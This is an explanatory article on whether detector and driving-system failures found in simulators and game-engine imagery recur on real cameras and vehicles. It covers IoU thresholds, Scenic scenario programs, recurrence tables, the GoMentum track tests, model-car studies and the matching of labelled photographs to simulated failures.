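# Do detector failures found in game-engine imagery recur on real camera images?

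## What it means for a simulated detection failure to recur

An object detector is a neural network that draws a box around each object in an image and names its class, such as car or pedestrian. Automated vehicles use detectors to find things to avoid in camera images. Some of the worst detector mistakes happen in scenes that a test driver rarely meets or could not stage safely. Engineers therefore also test detectors on images from driving simulators and video games, where they can put a car anywhere, in any weather, as often as they like.

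Such tests turn up many failures, but the same detector might not fail in front of a real camera. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, explain that a failure in simulation may be an artefact of the synthetic sensor data, or it may persist when real data replace them. In the second case, the failure recurs. However, people use "recur" for several different findings, and a study can establish one without establishing the others.

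### Boxes and overlap

For each object it finds, a detector outputs the corners of a rectangle, a class and a confidence score. A tester compares the rectangle with the true box, which a human annotator draws on a photograph and a simulator can compute from the scene. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

Suppose a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and a detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IoU is 4,000 / 6,000, or about 0.67.

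Whether a detection counts as a failure depends on how much the predicted box must overlap the true one, measured as intersection over union (IoU). *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2018) accepts a box when its IoU exceeds 0.5. KITTI, a widely used benchmark of photographs taken from a moving car, requires an overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists (cvlibs, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*). A box around a car with an IoU of 0.6 would therefore pass in *Scenic* and fail in KITTI. Two studies with different thresholds can thus disagree about how many failures recur even if their detectors behave identically.

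A detection failure is a missed object, a false box, or a box that fits its object too poorly to pass the threshold. Testers usually summarise failures over a set of images with precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of the true objects that it finds. A badly placed box lowers both, since it counts as a false box and leaves the object without a match. If a detector draws three boxes for a single car and one of them fits, its recall on that image is 100% and its precision is 33.3%. To call a whole scene a failure, the tester needs another rule, such as that at least one car lacks a matching box.

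### How a game engine makes the picture

A game engine stores a scene as a set of objects, light sources and a virtual camera. Each object is a mesh of small triangles with images, called textures, stretched over it. The engine's renderer turns the scene into an image by projecting the triangles onto the screen, finding the surface nearest the camera at each pixel, and computing that pixel's colour.

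Many games split the last step in two. *MGS V Graphics Study* (Courrèges, 2017) examines a frame from one such game, whose engine first stores the properties of the visible surfaces and leaves the final lighting for later. Courrèges, a software engineer, notes several similar elements in Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V), the game behind much of the early work on simulated detector failures. GTA V begins each frame by rendering a view of the surroundings in all directions, which it later uses for reflections (Courrèges, quoted in Slashdot's *Reverse-Engineering GTA V*). Last, it applies effects to the finished picture, including a glow around bright areas, an adjustment of the brightness range, and imitation lens flares, which copy a defect of real lenses (Courrèges, 2015, *GTA V*).

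These techniques are designed to produce images that convince a player and take a fraction of a second to compute, but a detector may respond to differences that a player would never notice. The domain gap is the difference between rendered and real images that changes a network's output. It consists of an appearance gap, due to textures, light and camera effects, and a content gap, due to which objects appear and how they are arranged. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, names sources of both, including sensor characteristics, background complexity and scene composition. The review covers detectors trained on synthetic images and then applied to real ones. In simulation testing, the 
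detector has often been trained on photographs and is then tested on game imagery.

A failure is a renderer artefact if the rendering alone causes it and nothing in the real world corresponds to it. One way to look for such artefacts is to repeat the test in other simulators, as *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) does.

### Searching for failures with scenario programs

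Placing cars by hand is slow, and placing them uniformly at random gives sideways cars and cars inside other cars. Scenic, a programming language from the University of California, Berkeley, lets an engineer instead write a short program that defines a probability distribution over scenes. The line `ego = Car` creates the car that carries the camera, and a second line, `Car`, adds another. Neither line specifies a position, so Scenic places each car at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. Changing the second line to `Car ahead of ego by Range(5, 15)` would put that car 5 to 15 metres in front of the camera car. Scenic discards any scene that breaks a condition stated with `require`. By default, it also requires that objects do not intersect and that the camera car can see them.

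A program in the Scenic language specifies a scene's geometry and settings such as the weather and time of day, and whichever renderer receives the scene draws it. The program contains no pixels, so a tester can also compare it with the labels of real photographs. GTA V offers no usable map, so to connect Scenic to the game, Fremont and colleagues traced the roads from a bird's-eye picture of the game world. They then had to remove by hand the images in which cars had landed on pavements or central reservations. Leaving those images in would have widened the content gap.

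Falsification is an automated search of a simulator's settings for a case that violates a stated requirement. VerifAI, a companion toolkit to Scenic, draws settings from a scenario program, runs the simulation and computes a robustness value, which is positive when the system meets the requirement and negative when it does not. Some of its search methods use this value to steer the next choice of settings towards violations.

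In *Scenic*, a longer paper on the language, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran VerifAI on a driving agent in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The agent had to turn right while staying more than 5 metres from a car that runs a red light. A closest approach of 7 metres gives a robustness value of 2, and one of 4 metres gives −1. The agent violated the requirement in about 21% of 2,000 simulations on one map and about 17% of 2,000 on another. It had no perception components, so images played no part in these violations. For a detector, the requirement might be that every nearby car gets a box with an IoU above 0.5, and the robustness value could be the lowest IoU in the scene minus 0.5.

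A search of this kind keeps any case with a low enough value, whether the cause is a weakness in the detector or in the rendering. The cases it keeps are also not a random sample of traffic. Both facts affect what a tester can conclude when some of those cases recur on real camera images.

### An example in which nothing real was at stake

*SqueezeDet* (2017) introduced a small, fast detector and reported state-of-the-art accuracy on KITTI's photographs. In 2018, Fremont and colleagues trained the detector on 5,000 images from Driving in the Matrix, a collection of GTA V screenshots, and wrote a Scenic program that puts one car partly behind another. Precision was 72.9% on 200 ordinary screenshots and 62.8% on 200 images of overlapping cars. Recall rose from 37.1% to 65.7%, presumably because each overlap image held only two cars while the screenshots could hold many. The weakness was therefore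 more in the quality of the boxes than in missed cars. When the researchers replaced 250 of the training images with overlap images, precision on overlapping cars rose to 68.9%, and results on the ordinary screenshots stayed the same. GTA V rendered every training and test image.

The detector learned from GTA V, so testing it on more GTA V images involves no domain gap. Its trouble with overlapping cars is real, but the evidence covers only one network in one game. If the tester had instead used a SqueezeDet trained on KITTI's photographs, the same rendered scenes would have combined overlap with unfamiliar rendering, and a failure alone would not show which was the cause. Finding out whether the weakness recurs requires testing the detector on photographs of overlapping cars, and neither design includes that test.

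Fremont and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on the Matrix images detected cars well in real photographs. Good average accuracy on photographs doesn't show whether the weakness on overlapping cars persists there. The percentages are also out of date because they come from a 2017 network.

### Four claims under one word

In the strictest sense, a simulated failure recurs when the same detector also fails on the scene's real counterpart, with the same objects in the same places. A tester has to stage or find that real scene. The cleanest evidence comes from paired images, one real and one rendered, of the same scene from the same viewpoint. These take a lot of work to make, because someone must either model a real place in detail or stage a simulated scene with real vehicles.

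An engineer who wants to know what to fix may care more about a looser claim, that the same kind of scene fails more often than usual. Kim and colleagues define "kind" by matching real images to scenario programs. Each real image has a label that records the position, heading and class of each object. The label matches a program if the program could have generated that arrangement with a probability density above zero. Only features that appear in both the label and the program count, and the real scene may contain extra objects. An image that passes this test is a matched photograph of the simulated failure. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues test the matching algorithm but do not run a detector on the matches.

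Whether a simulated failure recurs depends heavily on which details its description leaves open. In another of the 2018 experiments, Fremont and colleagues took a single rendered car that SqueezeDet had detected as three and generated 150 variants of the scene for each of several descriptions. When only the car's model and colour could vary, the network's precision was 80.3%, close to its 83.1% on a general test set. Precision was 50.5% when only the background could vary and 61.3% when all three could. Each of these descriptions fits the original failure, so two testers who searched real photographs using different descriptions could disagree about whether the failure recurs without either making a mistake.

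Other studies compare overall failure rates on rendered and real images and find that they agree. Suppose a tester has 1,000 scenes in both rendered and real form, and the detector fails on 100 of the rendered ones and 100 of the real ones. The two sets of 100 may be identical or have no scene in common; by chance alone, they would share about 10. Matching rates therefore help with estimating average performance, but not with deciding whether to spend a week on a particular failure. Rates can also differ even when the simulation catches every real failure. If the detector fails on 300 of the rendered scenes and 100 of the real ones, with all 100 among the 300, the rates differ by a factor of three.

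Finally, people say that a failure recurs when the whole vehicle behaves unsafely again. That behavior depends on the detector and everything downstream of it, including the software that predicts what others will do, the planner and the brakes. A vehicle may stop in time even though its detector missed a pedestrian in one frame, or hit a pedestrian it had detected. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested simulated failures on a track, and five of eight runs were unsafe again. However, the vehicle detected obstacles with a laser scanner, so this result isn't evidence about camera detectors.

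Their track runs show that the same outcome can have different causes, a difficulty that affects all four claims. Two runs of one test case were unsafe. The researchers traced the first, a collision, to software that failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, and attributed the other to a planner that kept switching between yielding and overtaking. The same can happen with a single image. A detector might miss a rendered car because of how the game draws reflections on its paint, and miss the real car in the same position because of low sun. A tally would count this as a recurrence, but retraining on the rendered image might not help the detector find the real car. Changing one feature at a time in both settings, to see whether the failure disappears in both, would give better evidence of a shared cause.

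### The two-by-two table

For claims about individual scenes or kinds of scene, the basic evidence is four counts. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenes in simulation and the detector fails on 100. The tester then obtains a real counterpart of every scene, including the 900 on which the detector succeeded.

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | 40 (recurrence) | 60 (false alarm) | 100 |
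| **Passes in simulation** | 90 (false confidence) | 810 | 900 |
| **Total** | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The recurrence rate is the share of simulated failures whose real counterparts also fail, here 40 of 100, or 40%. A false alarm is a case that fails in simulation but passes in reality, and false confidence is the reverse. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, use the same two terms and point out that the errors have different consequences. Engineers who get a false alarm look for a defect that does not exist, while false confidence leaves a real one undetected.

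An error rate is close to meaningless here without its denominator, because each kind of error can yield two quite different percentages. The 60 false alarms are 60% of the simulated failures but only 7% of the 870 scenes that pass in reality. The 90 cases of false confidence are 10% of the scenes that pass in simulation but 69% of all real failures.

Overall agreement is an even worse summary. The simulated and real results match on 40 + 810 = 850 scenes, or 85%, but predicting that every scene would pass, without running any simulation, would be right 87% of the time.

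Is a recurrence rate of 40% good? Nobody can tell from the top row. The comparison that matters is with the scenes that passed in simulation, of which 90 in 900, or 10%, fail in reality. A simulated failure therefore makes a real failure four times as likely, and the simulation has picked up something about the detector that carries over. It has also found only 40 of the 130 real failures, or 31%. Now keep the top row fixed and change the number of real failures among the 900 passing scenes:

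| Real failures among the 900 | Failure rate among passing scenes | Recurrence rate ÷ that rate | Real failures that simulation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1% | 40 | 40 of 49 (82%) |
| 90 | 10% | 4 | 40 of 130 (31%) |
| 360 | 40% | 1 | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| 540 | 60% | 0.67 | 40 of 580 (7%) |

The recurrence rate is 40% in every line. In the first line, the simulator is an excellent guide to where the detector will fail. In the third, real scenes fail 40% of the time whether or not they failed in simulation, so the tester could have done as well by choosing 100 scenes at random. In the last line, scenes that failed in simulation are somewhat less likely to fail in reality than scenes that passed. A study that tests only its simulated failures, on the road or in photographs, cannot distinguish these situations because it measures only the recurrence rate. Testing a random sample of the scenes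 that passed in simulation is enough to estimate the missing rate.

The tester's choice of scenes also affects the results. Suppose the tester had taken 500 scenes that fail in simulation and 500 that pass, with the same real failure rates as in the main example. Then 200 of the first group and 50 of the second would fail in reality. The recurrence rate is still 40% and the ratio is still 4, but simulation now appears to have found 200 of 250 real failures, or 80%, up from 31%, even though the simulator is the same. Falsification shifts the mix in this way because its purpose is to collect failures, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that scenarios chosen to expose failures do not directly estimate how often those failures occur in operation. A search that concentrates on one weakness may also return a hundred near-copies of a single failure. The recurrence rate over those near-copies will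 be close to 0% or 100% and will rest on roughly one observation.

Tables of this kind have been filled in for pairs of simulators. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) run the same driving scenarios in a fast, simplified simulator and a slower, more realistic one, and sort the disagreements by which simulator exposes the failure. They treat failures that only the realistic simulator exposes as more serious. Their realistic simulator takes the place of reality in the table above, so their counts measure agreement between two simulators. For comparisons with reality, Lambertenghi and colleagues, who mapped 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests, still call for new benchmarks of paired runs that report all four counts. They also want routine scenarios kept separate from those near the pass mark, where a small difference can change the result. For example,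 if a detector reaches an IoU of 0.52 on a rendered car and 0.48 on the real one, a threshold of 0.5 makes that a case of false confidence, although the two boxes fit almost equally well.

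## Re-running simulated failures with physical vehicles

A tester can check whether a simulated failure recurs in reality by staging the same scene with a physical vehicle. This is slow and costs far more than searching recorded driving data for similar scenes, but the tester controls where everyone stands and when they move, and can run the scene again. However, a track test usually produces a result for the whole vehicle rather than for the detector alone.

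### The GoMentum Station experiment

Fremont and colleagues re-ran simulated failures in a track test at GoMentum Station, a site in Concord, California, with 19 miles of roads. To build a digital copy of one area of the site, they drove around it collecting laser scans, photographs and position data. They turned the scans into a 3D mesh of the road surface and its surroundings, and textured it using tens of thousands of photographs. They then loaded the result into LGSVL, an open-source driving simulator from LG.

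The scenario is a right turn at an intersection. A pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. Fremont and colleagues fixed the starting positions and the pedestrian's speed, 1 metre per second, and wrote a Scenic program that drew three values at random:

- the delay before the pedestrian sets off, between 7 and 15 seconds
- the distance the pedestrian walks before hesitating, between 4 and 7 metres
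- the length of the hesitation, between 1 and 3 seconds

To pass, the car had to keep its centre more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre throughout. The car's centre is 2.1 metres behind its front bumper and 0.95 metres from its sides. The rule is therefore stricter beside the car, where the pedestrian's centre must be more than 1.55 metres from its side, than in front, where just over 40 centimetres from the bumper is enough.

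The researchers used VerifAI to simulate 1,294 cases, of which about 26 (2%) broke the rule. Most of these formed one cluster, in which the pedestrian hesitated after a short walk. In others, the pedestrian set off late. The researchers left these out because the track equipment could not easily stage them, so the track results cover only some of the ways the simulated car failed.

The researchers chose seven cases. F1 and F2 failed in simulation. M1, M2 and M3 passed, but their settings were close to those of failing cases, and the researchers called them marginal. S1 and S2 passed, as did all the cases with settings close to theirs.

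The real car was a 2018 Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, a January 2019 version of the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. A motorised pulley pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. It could not release the dummy automatically at the right moment, so a person started a countdown when the car moved off and released the dummy by hand. A one-second error would put the dummy a metre out of place. Eight people spent half a day setting up, and about 25 runs took another half day.

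The team completed 23 runs. The distances below are from centre to centre, and anything of 2.5 metres or less counts as unsafe.

| Case | Closest approach in simulation (m) | Closest approach in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
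| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Scenarios that failed in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), compared with 1 of 15 (6.7%) for scenarios that passed. One of the five, the first run of F1, ended in a collision. The car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood in the road, and hit it.

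### How much five out of eight can show

With so few runs, the percentages are rough. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval is 24.5% to 91.5% for the 5 of 8 simulated failures that were also unsafe on the track, and 68.1% to 99.8% for the 14 of 15 simulated passes that were also safe there. The true rate of unsafe runs among simulated passes could therefore be from almost zero to about 32%, which overlaps with the interval for simulated failures. Still, the difference between the two groups is hard to attribute to chance. If the simulated result had no bearing on the track result, a split at least this lopsided would occur in about 0.9% of experiments (Fisher's exact test).

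All of these figures treat the runs as independent, but they are not, because the eight runs of simulated failures come from only two cases, F1 and F2, with similar settings. Counting cases instead of runs leaves seven observations. F1 and F2 had the highest shares of unsafe track runs, and a random choice of two cases from the seven would pick them 1 time in 21, or 4.8%. With two failing and five passing cases, this is the strongest result possible by this measure.

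Running eight different simulated failures once each would have used the same number of track runs and given a better estimate of the recurrence rate, though it would not have shown how much repeated runs of the same failure differ. An estimate accurate to about ten percentage points would require around 90 independent failures, more than three times as many as the search found.

The experiment includes simulated passes, so it avoids the worst problem of testing failures alone. But the researchers chose three of the five passing cases because they were marginal, so their unsafe rate doesn't describe simulated passes in general. This matters because passes outnumbered failures by almost 50 to 1. If 1 in 15 of all the passing cases were unsafe in reality, that would be about 85 unsafe cases, compared with about 16 among the 26 simulated failures, and simulation would have found only 16% of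 the unsafe cases. The real figure is probably higher, since most passing cases were not marginal. The five runs of S1 and S2 were all safe, but the exact confidence interval for 0 of 5 still extends to 52%.

### A near miss in a case that passed

Among the scenarios that passed in simulation, only the first track run of M3 was unsafe. In simulation, the car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian. On the track, it came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, and at one point it would have reached the dummy in 0.75 seconds at its current speed, the shortest such time in all 23 runs.

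Fremont and colleagues had expected any such surprise to come from a marginal case, but M3 was marginal only because its settings resembled those of failing cases. By closest approach in simulation, it was the second safest of the seven cases and safer than S1. An engineer who ranked the cases that passed in simulation by distance, and track-tested the closest first, would have put M3 near the end of the list. The behaviour of cases with similar settings was the better guide here, although a single run is weak evidence for a general rule.

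Repeated runs of the same case differed widely. The closest approach in M2 ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 metres, a wider range than that of the seven simulated distances. One run of S1 was safe by 29 centimetres, and the other two by more than 5 metres. The first run of F2 counts as unsafe by 6 centimetres, and with a limit of 2.4 metres the recurrence rate would have been 4 of 8. With a single track run per case, the results would have depended on which run was used, since both F1 and F2 recur in the first run but only F1 recurs in the second.

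Some of this variation is unrelated to how well the simulator imitates reality. The hand-released dummy did not always move at the right moment, and errors in satellite positioning could shift the car's starting point. To partly correct for the dummy's timing, the researchers chose four track runs with accurate position records and simulated each five times, using the timings recorded on the track.

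They then compared the real and simulated paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst mismatch between two paths in either position or timing. Two paths that are identical except at one point, where they are 1 metre apart, have a distance of 1. The distance is also 1 if the car follows exactly the same path but does everything a second later. The average distance between a real path and its simulations ranged from 5.05 to 10.88, and was largest for the run that ended in the collision. The average distance between simulations of the same run was between 1.11 and 3.67.

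A second measure, dynamic time warping, averages the mismatch along the path instead of taking the worst point. By that measure, real and simulated paths were only 0.90 to 1.39 apart, or roughly a metre. The paths mostly stayed close and occasionally diverged a lot. The worst point usually matters most for safety. If engineers could show that the mismatch there stays small, they could extend a guarantee proved in simulation to the real car, but Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulation was not accurate enough for this. They noticed, for example, that the simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model driving slightly uphill. Repeated simulations also differed from one another. Because LGSVL is deterministic, those differences must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

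### Which part of the car failed

The experiment's most important limit for camera detectors is that Apollo located obstacles with LiDAR, a laser scanner, although the car also carried three cameras. A neural network processed the resulting point cloud. Simulated LiDAR has faults, such as too few points, but these differ from the faults of a rendered image.

The experiment also provides little evidence about perception of any kind. Fremont and colleagues replayed the track recordings to look for the cause of each unsafe run. They attributed only the collision to perception and four other runs to the planner. In the remaining run, Apollo had predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car and that it was safe to keep driving. They present these causes as hypotheses.

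They assigned causes only to the track runs. F1 may have failed in simulation because of the planner and on the track because the LiDAR network lost the pedestrian, in which case different faults led to the same unsafe outcome. The five unsafe runs are evidence that dangerous situations found by simulation can be dangerous on a real road. This is useful for choosing track tests, but it doesn't show whether a perception error found in simulation will recur with a physical vehicle.

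### Model cars that steer by camera

Researchers have also compared real and simulated camera-driven vehicles at a much smaller scale. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared the Donkey Car, an open-source model one sixteenth the size of a real car, with a simulated copy. The physical model drove around an 11-metre indoor track. The researchers built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and matched the simulated camera's field of view, frame rate and height to the real camera's.

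The car's only task was to stay on the track. A neural network computed its steering angle from camera images. The researchers tested three network designs, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, each trained to imitate a human driver. All three could complete 50 laps without leaving the track, so the researchers corrupted the camera images during driving to produce failures. They used 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and changes of brightness, at five strengths each. Across the three networks, this gave 285 conditions, and they drove one lap in simulation and one in reality under each.

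Each lap received a severity score from 0, if the car stayed on the track, to 15, if it left for good near the start. The score was the same in simulation and reality in 165 conditions (58%), worse in reality in 76 (27%) and worse in simulation in 44 (15%). Stocco and colleagues describe this as nearly 60% of configurations generalising from simulation to reality. That figure includes conditions where both laps succeeded, so it isn't the rate at which failures recurred.

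Their other counts give something close to a recurrence rate, if a lap counts as a failure whenever the car left the track, even briefly. The real car failed in 206 conditions, including 25 of the 86 in which the simulated car stayed on the track. It therefore also failed in 181 of the 199 conditions in which the simulated car failed.

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
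| **Fails in simulation** | 181 | 18 | 199 |
| **Passes in simulation** | 25 | 61 | 86 |
| **Total** | 206 | 79 | 285 |

The numbers are slightly uncertain because the researchers elsewhere count 88 simulated passes instead of 86. About 91% of the simulated failures recurred on the real car, which also failed in 29% of the conditions that passed in simulation. A real failure was therefore about three times as likely after a simulated failure as after a simulated pass. The 91% is less impressive given that the real car failed in 72% of all conditions. Much of the agreement may also be due to the heaviest noise or blur, which would make these networks fail in almost any setting.

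The agreement was worse for some image corruptions than for others. When the researchers altered brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the simulated car stayed on the track in 18 of 45 laps and the real car in 7. When they reduced the resolution or otherwise degraded the image's detail, the real car did slightly better than the simulated one, with 35 failure-free laps out of 45 against 30. A simulator can therefore underestimate failures from one type of corruption and overestimate them from another, and an average over all types hides this.

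The researchers also used adversarial perturbations, faint patterns calculated to mislead a particular network. They added one either to every camera image or only to images taken near a bend, and tried 12 variations on each design. The simulated car failed in 32 of the 36 tests. The real car failed in 22 of those 32, a recurrence rate of 69%, and in none of the other four. The rate varied widely between designs. All 12 simulated failures recurred with DAVE-2, 10 of 12 with Epoch and none of 8 with Chauffeur, so testing only one design could have given a misleading picture of how often such failures recur.

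Stocco and colleagues trained each design twice, once on simulated laps and once on real ones, and tested each version in the environment it was trained in. The two versions in every comparison shared an architecture but had learned different weights from different images, so a mismatch could come from the training as well as from the rendering. The study therefore doesn't measure recurrence in the strict sense.

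Measuring a network's uncertainty may help with false confidence. Randomly switching off parts of a network tends to change its steering angle more when its prediction is uncertain, so the researchers used this variation to measure uncertainty. They split the 86 tests that passed in simulation at the median uncertainty. The more uncertain group of 42 included 21 of the 25 tests that failed in reality, whereas 42 chosen at random would include about 12. Running only those 42 with the physical vehicle would have saved about 13 hours of driving. The researchers chose the cut-off from the same data, so the method still needs a trial on new tests.

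### Replacing one part of the simulation at a time

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided the problem of separate training by using the same DAVE-2 network, unchanged, in simulation and reality. They trained it on about 180,000 real camera images to drive a Donkey Car. They also put obstacles on the track, so the network had to react to objects as well as lane markings.

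They compared four kinds of test. At one extreme, everything was simulated, and at the other a real car drove around real obstacles. The two in between combined real and simulated parts:

- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drove on the real floor, but the network received images rendered from the car's current position. A motion-capture system tracked the car so that the rendered view moved with it.
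- In mixed-reality testing, the network received images from the real camera, into which the simulator had inserted rendered obstacles.

The researchers ran the same tests on a second driving system, which used a depth sensor they call LiDAR. The system grouped nearby points into obstacles and planned a path around them. Of the three layouts, the easy one had obstacles on straight stretches, the hard one had an obstacle on a bend and another immediately after it, and the third was in a room that the camera network had not been trained on. The table gives the share of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

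| System and layout | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera, hard | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera, new room | 0/3 | not run | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| LiDAR, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| LiDAR, hard | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| LiDAR, new room | 0/3 | not run | 0/3 | 0/3 |

The camera-driven car failed every simulated run of the hard layout but none of the real ones. In the new room, it failed every real run and no simulated run. The same network and simulator thus produced a consistent false alarm in the first setting and consistent false confidence in the second. None of the camera network's five simulated failures recurred with the real car, but all five were repeats of one layout, so they count as a single case. A difference of five failures to none is unlikely to be chance, while three to none would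 arise by chance in 1 experiment in 10.

The tests in between help to explain the false alarm. The simulator modelled the car's movement badly: at the same throttle setting, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one, and when steering left it turned with a radius 45% too small. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car supplied the movement, but the camera network still failed all five runs, so faulty physics was not needed to cause the failures. With real images and rendered obstacles, all five failures disappeared. Because the obstacles were still artificial, the most likely cause is the rendering of everything else, such as the floor, the lane markings and the room.

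The failure is therefore a renderer artefact, and the four-way comparison supports this conclusion better than a simple mismatch between simulation and reality would. Some doubt remains because vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests differ both in the background and in how the obstacles look against it. The simulator was also not fully photorealistic, as Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge, so the gap may be larger than it would be with an industrial simulator.

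In the new room, the real surroundings caused errors in a network that had trained only in another room. Mixed-reality tests reproduced all three failures because they used the real surroundings, while simulation reproduced none. The researchers suggest that the simulator's unchanging visuals hid the difference between the rooms. For this network, the surroundings seem to have mattered more than whether the obstacles were real.

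The LiDAR system failed half its real runs of the hard layout but none of its simulated ones. To find out why, the researchers bypassed its perception and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The real car then completed all eight runs, which suggests that perception caused the failures. The same substitution at GoMentum, in both simulation and reality, could have shown whether Apollo's failures depended on losing sight of the pedestrian. The test isn't possible on a car that steers directly from camera images, because it has no separate list of obstacles to replace.

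For the LiDAR system, vehicle-in-the-loop testing came closer to the real number of failures, with two in eight runs, but this was partly luck, because the car hit a different obstacle and left the track in a different place. Counting failures alone would suggest partial recurrence. Mixed-reality testing produced the same number of failures as real-world testing, with collisions at the same location, though the cars left the track at slightly different points.

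### What steering can reveal about detection

A steering network outputs a steering angle, without boxes or classes. When a car driven by such a network avoids an obstacle, nobody can tell from the angle alone whether the network responded to the obstacle, to nearby lane markings or to some feature of the room that happened to appear with obstacles in training. When the car leaves the track, every obstacle may have been in clear view.

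A lap depends on a long series of images, and each image depends on how the car steered before it. Stocco and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between steering angles in simulation and reality during undisturbed driving, but the cars' positions on the track differed. If networks can produce similar outputs and still follow different paths, the outcome of a lap is weak evidence of whether the network made the same error on any given image.

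The mechanism does carry over to camera detectors, which turn pixels into a decision as steering networks do. The hard layout shows that rendering alone can change a steering network's decision enough to create a failure, and the new room shows that a clean simulated background can conceal one. It would be surprising if detectors were immune to either effect. But the recurrence rates, whether 91% or zero, come from particular model cars on particular tracks, and there is no reason to expect the same rates for a pedestrian detector.

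Mixed-reality testing could be applied directly to a detector, since inserting rendered cars or pedestrians into real camera images separates the object's appearance from that of its surroundings. But the inserted objects have to be in the right place. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the IoU between real obstacles and rendered ones meant to occupy the same spot. For a single obstacle, it was between 0.68 and 0.90, depending on distance. For two obstacles side by side, it fell from 0.75 at 40 centimetres to 0.29 at 160 centimetres. If a tester judged detections by the real obstacle's position, with an IoU threshold of 0.5, a detector that drew a perfect box around the rendered obstacle would fail at 160 centimetres. To avoid this, the tester has to compute the true box from the rendered object.

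Neither model-car study began with an automated search for failures. Stocco and colleagues applied a fixed list of disturbances, and Lambertenghi and colleagues designed their layouts by hand. The GoMentum study found failures by falsification and used a full-size car, but its obstacle detection relied on LiDAR. A closer test of the question would search for failures of a camera detector, stage both failing and passing scenes for a full-size car, and record the detector's bounding boxes in simulation and on the track.

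Full-size cars are common in research on the gap between simulation and reality, but mostly for purposes other than re-running simulated failures. In their 2026 mapping of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues found 76 that used one. The largest group, 28 studies, concerned how the vehicle moves, and 19 concerned the behaviour of the driving system as a whole. Only eight of the 235 studies reported how often a system passed, failed or handed control back to a human. Official guidelines on virtual testing also recommend physical comparisons, but Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that a comparison supports claims only about the parts and conditions it covers. For example, a car's braking may match its simulation even though its detector misses different pedestrians in simulation and on the road.

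## Searching real driving data for scenes that match a simulated failure

Some of the traffic photographs that companies and universities have already labelled may show the kind of scene in which a detector failed in simulation. In 2021, Kim and colleagues proposed searching these photographs instead of rebuilding scenes on a track. An engineer writes the failing scene as a Scenic program, an algorithm finds the labelled photographs that the program could have generated, and the engineer runs the detector on them. If the dataset includes true bounding boxes, the engineer can score the detector separately from the planner and brakes.

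### What counts as a match

A photograph matches a program if the program could have generated its labelled scene, leaving aside extra objects and any features that only one side records. To state this exactly, let O be the objects in the photograph's label, F their features, and s(o, f) the value of feature f for object o. Let O′, F′ and s′ be the same for a generated scene. The photograph matches the program if the program can generate some scene for which a mapping C exists that

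- assigns each object in O′ to a different object in O, and
- satisfies s′(o′, f) = s(C(o′), f) for every object o′ in O′ and every feature f in both F and F′.

A program with two cars can match a photograph with two cars and a cyclist. To exclude photographs with extra objects, an engineer can require the mapping to include every object in the photograph.

### Checking one photograph

In the paper's main example, the program describes a camera car on a road and a second car 4 to 10 metres ahead of it, outside any intersection. Suppose a photograph's label puts the camera car at (100, 50) on a map measured in metres, heading north. Car A is at (100, 57), also heading north, and car B is at (96, 80), heading south. The algorithm first assigns the program's second car to B.

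1. **Position of the camera car.** The map stores the road as a polygon, which the algorithm cuts into triangles. One of them contains (100, 50), so the position is possible.
2. **Heading of the camera car.** The program gives no heading, so Scenic's default applies and the car must face along the road. Traffic here runs north, as does the car.
3. **Position of the second car.** The algorithm needs a distance d between 4 and 10 for which (100, 50 + d) is the labelled position. No such distance exists for B, so the algorithm drops this assignment and tries A, for which d = 7 works.
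4. **Heading of the second car.** Car A also faces along the road.
5. **Remaining conditions.** Car A is outside the intersection, so the photograph matches.

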